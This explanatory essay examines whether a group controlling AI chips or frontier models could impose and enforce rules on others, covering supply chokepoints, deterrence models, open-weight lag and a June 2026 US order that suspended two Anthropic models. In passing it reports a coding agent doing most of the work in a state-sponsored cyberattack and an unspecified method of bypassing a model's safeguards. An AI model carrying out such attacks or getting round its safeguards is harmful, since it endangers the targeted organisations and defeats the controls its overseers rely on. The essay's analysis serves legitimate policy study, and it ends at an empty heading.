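# Could a small group that controls compute or frontier AI models impose rules on everyone else and enforce them?

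## What a small group would need in order to rule through AI

The most capable AI systems depend on specialised chips that very few firms can make, and a small number of companies in the United States and China train those systems. Most governments, businesses and researchers elsewhere buy or borrow what these companies produce, so the people who decide who gets the chips and models control something many others need. Suppose they announced a rule, such as a ban on anyone outside their circle training a model above a certain size, and threatened to stop supplying chips to anyone who broke it. Could they make everyone else obey?

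In June 2026, a US export directive led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days. But governing people takes much more than withdrawing a product they use. A controlling coalition (the firms, states or people who jointly decide who gets the chips or models) would need a governance regime, meaning a set of rules for others and some way of detecting and responding to breaches.

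### Chips, training and weights

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. To train a model, a developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the strength of its internal connections until its outputs improve. These strengths are stored as numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, the most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes compute, and newer "reasoning" models need more because they work through intermediate steps before answering.

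A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Most developers keep these models closed, meaning that the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Customers send requests to those servers, and the developer can refuse a customer or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Hosting sites can later remove the files, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall copies people have already stored or reposted. Stolen weights from a closed model would be about as hard to recall. The report says there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of such theft as of December 2025, but describes it as doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Capability can also leak without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model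 on a stronger model's outputs.

Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. Buyers need thousands of them in large data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide, and regulators can count the chips. The supply chain also has several chokepoints, stages with so few providers that one of them can deny the product to others.

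Control of a hosted model takes effect faster than control of chips, however. A company that hosts a closed model can cut off a customer the same day, whereas a chipmaker that refuses the next shipment leaves the chips it has already delivered running (unless it has built some means of control into them). But control of chips also gives some power over people who hold open weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a government with a copy but no large data centre would get little use from it. That government could still use a smaller model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that countries without AI chips can download reduced versions of open models and run them on conventional servers.

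### From having control to keeping rules in force

To get from controlling the chips to ruling the world, a small group would have to achieve at least four things, and it could succeed at one and fail at the next.

Controlling chips or frontier models means deciding who gets them, which doesn't by itself make anyone obey a rule. Imposing a rule once means getting others to accept a demand, as when a government signs a promise about how it will use its chips because it wants this year's shipment. Enforcing the rule means detecting when that government trains the forbidden model anyway, and responding in a way that leaves it worse off than if it had complied. Keeping the rule in force means doing this for years or decades, while chips improve, rivals build chip factories and the group's members fall out with one another.

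Sastry and colleagues make a related distinction between visibility (knowing who is building and using advanced AI), allocation (influencing who can build it) and enforcement. A supplier may have plenty of influence over allocation but almost no visibility, because it knows where it shipped the chips but not what the buyer runs on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a concentration of power does not by itself establish lasting disempowerment. Someone who claims that it does has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That seems the right burden of proof, and it applies equally to anyone who hopes that such a regime would keep the peace.

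Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible outcome if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up. He later called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other superiority great enough for its holder to overcome all opposition and dominate the world. Whether a lead in AI would ever grow that large is disputed. A group that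 fell well short of a singleton could still rule in some respect, for example by enforcing one rule about training runs while leaving taxes and borders alone.

### Who would rule, and over whom

The ruler might be a firm, a state, or a coalition of states and firms. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress, considers which of these could become a de facto world government by being first to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It rates the firm weakest, because the firm's own government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the firm, and can take it over once its power becomes obvious. A government's project faces no such threat at home, but other countries could demand a copy of the model's weights and threaten war or withhold components needed to make chips. Forethought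 judges a multilateral project harder to restrain, since it would combine more military power, could include the entire semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries outside. But its members would all have to want the same rule enforced against the same target at the same time.

What a group would need also depends on whom it wants to rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could concentrate power both within countries and between them, and the obstacles in the two cases have little in common. At home, a state already has police, courts and tax records, but its rulers are limited by their need for people to staff them. *AI-enabled coups*, which lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, notes that even dictators rely on others to bear arms and run government offices. A ruler who could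 replace those people with AI would no longer be limited by their refusal to cooperate.

States have no common police force that a group could capture or replace. A target state has its own army and engineers, and may be able to build or buy a substitute for whatever the coalition withholds. Power over a domestic population therefore implies little about power over other states, and vice versa. A chip-producing country might be able to cut off a distant buyer's chip supply but have no way to inspect the buyer's data centres. An autocrat could search every building in his own country and still depend entirely on imported chips.

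### When a target complies

The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual starting point for thinking about obedience. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a state or firm facing a rule about AI, the comparison comes down to three quantities. Let g be the target's gain from breaking the rule, L its loss if the coalition sanctions it, and p the chance that the coalition both detects the breach and imposes the sanction. The target complies when

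p × L > g.

Suppose the target would gain g = 10 from a breach, in arbitrary units, and lose 40 if its chip supply were cut off. The chance of a sanction, p, then has to exceed 10/40, or 0.25, so the coalition can miss nearly three breaches in four and still deter the target. If the target finds a substitute, such as a rival's chips or an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and would lose only 20 from the cut-off, p has to exceed 0.5. If the substitute improves until the loss is 10 or less, even certain punishment gives the target no reason to comply.

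Substitutes are a realistic possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models lag the closed frontier by only several months. Targets also create substitutes deliberately. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that this was enough to make Europe fund its own navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A threat to withhold something can thus reduce L before anyone carries it out. The coalition can raise L by supplying more to begin with, since a buyer with more on order has more to lose.

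The probability p is the chance of detecting a breach multiplied by the chance of punishing it once detected. A coalition that detects nine breaches in ten but punishes only a third of those has p = 0.3. That is enough to deter a breach when the loss is 40, but not when it is 20. In the formula, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its severity, but Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the probability matters more. He adds that none of the prominent theories explained why. If that view is right, p × L overstates how well a coalition can deter breaches by making up for weak detection with severe penalties. The gain, g, is also hard to estimate. A government that believes its survival depends on the forbidden model may put g so high that no cut-off could outweigh it.

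When a breach occurs, the coalition must also prefer carrying out its threat to ignoring the breach. Suppose it would lose 15 from cutting off an offender, through lost sales and retaliation, but only 8 from ignoring the breach, because others would start cheating too. It would then ignore the breach, and a target that understands this can treat p as zero, no matter how well the coalition detects breaches.

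The Nobel Prize's background paper *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces the point to Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence and to the economist Reinhard Selten, who turned it into a formal test. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player could do better by changing strategy alone, so it can rest on a threat that a player would never carry out. Selten's test, subgame perfection, requires each player's strategy to remain optimal at every later stage of the game, including those the players hope never to reach, which eliminates many equilibria that rest on such threats.

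Schelling looked for ways to make threats believable. A general can burn the bridges behind his own troops so that they can't retreat, but if both sides commit themselves to incompatible positions, the result is a disaster for both. A country can also threaten a risk of war instead of certain war, and raise that risk in small steps. Each step is credible because the country risks little by taking it, and even a modest probability of war may be enough to deter. A coalition holding chips could do something similar by delaying a shipment before cancelling the contract.

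### What enforcement without police can mean

Police enforcement relies on a permanent body of people with authority to find, seize and punish rule-breakers. "Enforcement without police" can mean quite different things, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

One is denial of supply. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, use "outcasting" for enforcement that denies the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership, and they find it in medieval Iceland and classic canon law as well as in modern public law. Their short statement of the thesis, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), discusses the World Trade Organization and argues that law enforcement need not involve physical force by the regime's officers. Denial works through L, so it has little effect on a target that already has what it needs. It also requires resolve from the coalition, because the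 largest buyer of chips may be both the one whose obedience matters most and the one whose loss would hurt the coalition most. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (2011), a commentary on the thesis, discusses Hathaway and Shapiro's observation that countries contributing a great deal to a regime are less likely to be outcast.

Technical prevention aims to make a breach impossible or laborious. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips a user can network together, hardware that an authority can restrict remotely, and training runs that require several parties' consent. Where this works, the target has to spend effort getting around the barrier, which reduces g, instead of weighing a punishment. People still do the ruling, with AI as their means. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers AI systems whose built-in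 constraints restrict what users can do, and concludes that the potential coercers are those who decide how the AI is aligned.

Automated enforcers would do the policing without human officers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that authorities today detect and punish only some breaches because human organisations have limited capacity, and that AI agents could permit "perfect enforcement", in which even the smallest infraction is detected and punished. In the terms used above, p would approach 1, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter. The paper also warns that this could crush civil disobedience, obstruct legal reform and give unprecedented power to the people who control the agents. All of this assumes that the agents can observe and reach the offender, which is much less safe to assume for a foreign military laboratory than for a citizen's bank account.

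Finally, parties may keep the rules out of self-interest. In a self-enforcing order, each party prefers to comply, given how the others will respond if it does not. Schelling explained that many agreements hold because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the momentary gain. Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 economics prize with him, worked out which outcomes long-run relationships can sustain. The Nobel Prize announcement for that year lists the circumstances that make cooperation harder: many participants, infrequent dealings, short time horizons, and actions that others cannot clearly observe. Bostrom imagined a worldwide version, a moral code under which followers favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted it and could monitor one another well enough, the rest would benefit from joining. Such an order might have no ruler. A small group could still draft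 its terms, but everyone else would have to prefer keeping them to breaking them.

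## Who controls the chips and leading models, and how long a lead lasts

A threat to withhold chips or models works only while the target can't get them elsewhere. This is often true of chips, because most stages of production depend on only a handful of capable companies. Models are easier to imitate, and trailing developers often match the leader's current model within months.

### The supply chain

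Chip production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, from the think tank MacroPolo, lists only one supplier of machines that use it, ASML in the Netherlands. A chipmaker without these machines can expose the same layer several times on an older machine, but that slows production and raises the cost.

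The next stage is fabrication, the manufacture of the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). MacroPolo puts TSMC's share of all advanced chips at 90 per cent.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The research group Epoch AI counts this memory separately from finished chips. Its *AI chip components documentation* explains that chip counts alone aren't enough to identify which component is limiting production.

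Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. Stanford HAI attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Add AMD and China's Huawei, and five designers account for the large majority of the total, by Epoch AI's count. Google is gaining ground. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would provide, twice the amount of the previous quarter. (The H100 dates from 2022, and analysts use "H100-equivalents" as a common unit for chips of different strength.)

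Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These figures cover ownership, but most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI expects their share to grow. Woodward and Rogoyski report that American and Chinese companies made all fifty of the top-ranked models.

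A coalition that controlled one of these stages could deny chips to a target, as long as the target had no substitute for what that stage provides. Securing the coalition's own supply would be much harder, because it would need the cooperation of companies at every stage. This puts model developers in a weak position. A developer can refuse to serve its customers, but the company that rents it chips, or the government that regulates both, can cut off the developer.

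*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chains for AI and nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, controls goods with both civilian and weapons uses, each made by 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, all from a handful of allied countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that only a small group would therefore need to participate actively in an agreement to withhold chips. He expects the concentration to last because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies still earn high margins despite attempts to compete with them.

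The comparison is good evidence that suppliers could coordinate to withhold chips more easily than nuclear equipment. It is weaker evidence about how long withholding them would matter, because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. Concentrated chip production also exposes the coalition, since a war over Taiwan would interrupt its own supply. China would probably suffer more, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

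### How much compute each country has

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about ninety per cent of the compute behind frontier AI is under American or Chinese control. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the report from the Washington think tank CNAS that they take the figure from, describes that compute as "in" the two countries. That is a slightly different claim, since a company can own or rent chips abroad.

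Other measures give similar totals. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the combined performance of known AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, or about 90 per cent together. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records, is that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves nearly a fifth for the rest of the world.

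The Chinese figures are the least certain. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) use Epoch AI's cluster data but treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Customs records can also miss smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total. A cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services.

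The United States and China together have ninety per cent of the world's compute, but they are rivals, so the combined figure can mislead as a measure of one group's power to rule others. A coalition containing both would be very different from one led by either. A coalition of the United States and its allies would have perhaps three-quarters to four-fifths of the world's compute and nearly all the chokepoints. China would have most of the remaining compute and would be the hardest country for that coalition to coerce.

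### China's own chips

China already has a company at each main stage of chipmaking. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC fabricates them and CXMT makes memory. How far behind they are matters because if China made enough chips to export, every other target would have a substitute too.

In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker: its best, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent.

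Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, probably because CXMT could not make enough of the high-bandwidth kind. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and in Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out during 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

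As Chinese memory production grows, processors become a bigger problem than memory. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to persist through 2030. Huawei plans to get around it by stacking layers of circuitry, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. Overall, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least the end of the decade.

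China could probably train a large model without foreign chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but that is still about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An H100 has a theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the site sustained 40 per cent of its peak, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the size of training run at which governments had begun to require extra scrutiny. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so 40 per cent may be too generous, but at 20 per cent the run would take about ten weeks.

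The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question.

The Chinese government also appears willing to accept worse chips for now to build up its own industry. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that when Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than anything they could get at home. Threatening to cut off a chip gives Washington little leverage if Beijing already discourages developers from buying it.

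### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and 7 points. Open models are therefore keeping pace with the frontier but not clearly catching up.

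The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Scores on public tests may overstate some models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to do well on tests they know about.

The most detailed comparison concerns Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In July 2026, a week after the model's release, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the assessment.

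The first test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 recently discovered flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

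The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten.

So two models only a few months apart can differ greatly in what they can do. A coalition could keep one specific capability, such as reliably breaking into browsers, to itself for a while even with a capable open model available. But the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers of those models would have had less of an advantage than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

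Many buyers care more about whether a model is good enough than whether it is the best. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers choose between many models. By 2026 they made up about 61 per cent of usage among the top models there. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably aren't typical of governments or large companies. But governments are building on open models too. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model.

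### Copying, theft and people

Some of the ways followers catch up depend on the leader. Distillation, for instance, means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so it requires access to those outputs. The leader can block suspicious accounts, but if it sells access to millions of customers, it can't be sure that none of them is collecting outputs for training. It could prevent distillation entirely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose the revenue and have no access to withdraw from anyone who disobeyed. It is uncertain how much distillation contributes to the followers' short lag.

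Theft could immediately eliminate the lag for a particular model. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, and a developer would need the highest ones to keep out a capable state. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached even the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Developers may well have improved since. A thief would still need a large data centre to run the model at scale, and would fall behind again when the developer released its next model, unless the thief could steal that too.

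Knowledge also moves with people. Engineers who change employers know which methods worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive experiments failed. The American lead depends heavily on people who came from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and they put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American developers at up to 70 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, note that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. That figure doesn't count departures, but treating foreign engineers as a security risk gives those already in the country a reason to leave.

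The United States has tried before to control a technology that people can copy. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the controls failed as academics published the methods, programmers shared software that used them, and American companies lobbied against the rules. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

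Open weights raise much the same problem, and industry has reacted similarly. After reports in July 2026 that the US government was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

The encryption precedent from the 1990s is less discouraging for a coalition that controls chips as well as models. Anyone with an ordinary computer could run encryption software, whereas the largest AI models need a data centre. A good encryption method also stays useful for decades, while a copied AI model soon falls behind the latest one. The precedent is therefore a good guide to what happens when a government tries to recall something people already have, but a weaker guide to whether it can keep the newest and largest systems scarce.

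### Falling compute requirements

Even without copying anything, a follower needs less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Woodward and Rogoyski say this progress halves the compute needed roughly every eight months, so the requirement falls by a little under 3-fold each year. They cite *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023 on text-prediction tests and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time.

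Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a coalition limits others' chips to stop them from reaching it. In three years, the requirement will be 27 times smaller if it falls 3-fold a year, and 216 times smaller if it falls 6-fold a year, which is slightly faster than the published interval.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
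| 1.8-fold | 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 5.3-fold | 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ operations |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10²³ operations |

After three years, the slow and fast ends of the published interval for algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 25, and nobody knows whether progress on text prediction before 2023 is a good guide to the capabilities a coalition would care about now. But even at the slowest rate in that interval, a chip limit just tight enough to prevent a training run today would be about six times too loose in three years. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limit, which would affect more and more people who had no interest in the forbidden capability. Chips also improve, so the cost of training a given model falls faster than the number of operations it requires. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate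 that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such gains that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. Its main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used better memory management and synthetic data to release a highly competitive model more cheaply than its American rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, suggesting that three years of chip controls may have sped China up by forcing it to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. This is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute. The gap could have narrowed even if the controls slowed China down, as long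 as other things sped it up by more.

### More compute also buys more

An advocate of chip controls could reply that this evidence measures the wrong thing, because the leader benefits from better algorithms too. By the time a follower can train a model as good as today's frontier model, the leader will have used its larger supply of compute to train a better one, and will be able to run many more copies of it.

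Some arithmetic shows how much this is worth. Suppose that better algorithms reach everyone at the same time, that they make compute 3 times as effective each year, and that the compute available for training grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024. Effective compute then grows by a factor of G = 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 a year. A follower with R times less compute than the leader will lag by

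ln R / ln G years.

With a 25-fold disadvantage, roughly the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, the lag is 1.6 years. On this view, the lag stays the same as long as the ratio does, however cheap last year's model becomes.

But open-weight models actually lag by only about four months, which corresponds to about a 2-fold disadvantage in the same formula. The calculation is crude, but the difference is too large to be a rounding error. Chinese developers use Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, some of them learn from the leaders' outputs, and American companies spend much of their compute on work other than training the next frontier model. A coalition that inferred its lead in capability from its share of chip production would badly overestimate that lead.

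A better argument for the reply is that a country with more chips can run more copies of a model. If it has 25 times as many chips as another country, it can run 25 copies of the same model for every one the other runs, and it keeps this advantage even if the weights leak. A given amount of computing power also runs more copies than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

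The right measure depends on the coalition's goal. If it wants to stop anyone from using AI to design a weapon, fixed capability is the right measure, since a single copy in the wrong hands may be enough. Such a ban can last only until the compute required falls within others' reach. If the coalition wants to outproduce its rivals, search their networks for weaknesses faster than they can repair them, or run more AI researchers than they can, relative compute matters more. Some expect that running more AI researchers would make a lead grow until nobody could catch up. Control of chip production could preserve the compute advantage for years after everyone has last year's model.

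## Coercion by cutting off access to models

Withdrawing a hosted model is the fastest sanction available to a controlling coalition. In June 2026, the US government caused such a withdrawal worldwide within hours. Most of the evidence on whether a cut-off can make anyone obey a rule comes from the theory of threats and the long record of economic sanctions.

### What a threat needs

Denial means coercion by withholding, or threatening to withhold, chips or access to a model. It can only work if the target depends on what the coalition might withhold and knows what the coalition wants. The target must also believe that the coalition will cut it off if it refuses but not if it complies, since a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Schelling made the same point about military force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he argued that the pain has to appear contingent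 on the victim's behaviour, so a threat needs at least an implied assurance that compliance will prevent the harm.

The earlier condition for obedience, p × L > g, compares the target's gain from a breach (g) with its loss from a sanction (L) multiplied by the chance of suffering it (p). It assumes that obedient targets are safe. Let q be the chance that the coalition cuts off a target that has complied. Complying then carries an expected loss of q × L, and the target complies when

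(p − q) × L > g.

Suppose a target would lose 40 if cut off and gain 10 by breaking a rule, and that rule-breakers have a 50% chance of being cut off. If those who comply are never cut off, breaking the rule adds an expected loss of 20, which exceeds the gain, so the target complies. If those who comply are cut off 30% of the time, the added expected loss falls to 8 and the target breaks the rule, although the threat against rule-breakers is as severe and as likely as before. A coalition that cuts people off arbitrarily may therefore frighten everyone and still get less obedience than a predictable one.

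*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on strategy, argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the coalition more than the target. Suppose the coalition would lose 15 in sales from a cut-off and the target would lose only 12. If the coalition would lose 20 by ignoring the breach, because other governments would start training the forbidden model too, then cutting off the target is still its better choice. The target should expect to be cut off, though a loss of 12 may not be enough to deter it.

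Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are inherently persuasive, while others have to be made persuasive or are bound to look like bluffs. Nobody doubted that Britain would defend its own beaches in the Second World War, but declaring war over Poland was a deliberate policy choice. Similarly, a threat to stop selling a model with strong hacking skills to an enemy's army is much easier to believe than a threat to cut off a friendly country's banks and hospitals because its government trained one forbidden model.

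### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states can make such threats. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub if the state has legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. It can deny others access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their two case studies is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

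*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. On that definition, the ability to switch something off gives a state only a possible source of leverage, which it still has to turn into a concession.

Hosted models allow both effects because every request passes through the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customer data from that model to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected this way in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about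 thirty organisations, and the agent had done an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine.

The same limit applies to a coalition trying to enforce a rule. By hosting the model, the coalition can see what customers ask it to do, but it can't see a training run in a government's own data centre unless the engineers there use the hosted model for help. Once the coalition cuts off a suspect, it also loses the ability to monitor that suspect through the model.

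### The order of June 2026

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

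A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to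 Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5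 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

On 30 June, he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

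### What set off the order

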